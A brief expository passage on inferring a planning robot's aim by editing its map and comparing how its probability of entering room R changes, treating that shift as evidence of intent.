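We can't tell from the policy alone whether the robot took the lift to get to R or for some other reason. To find out, we can correct its map. If it then goes through the door, its probability of entering R rises from 0.05 to 0.9, and this increase is much better evidence of its aim than either probability alone. The test requires a robot that plans with a map we can edit.
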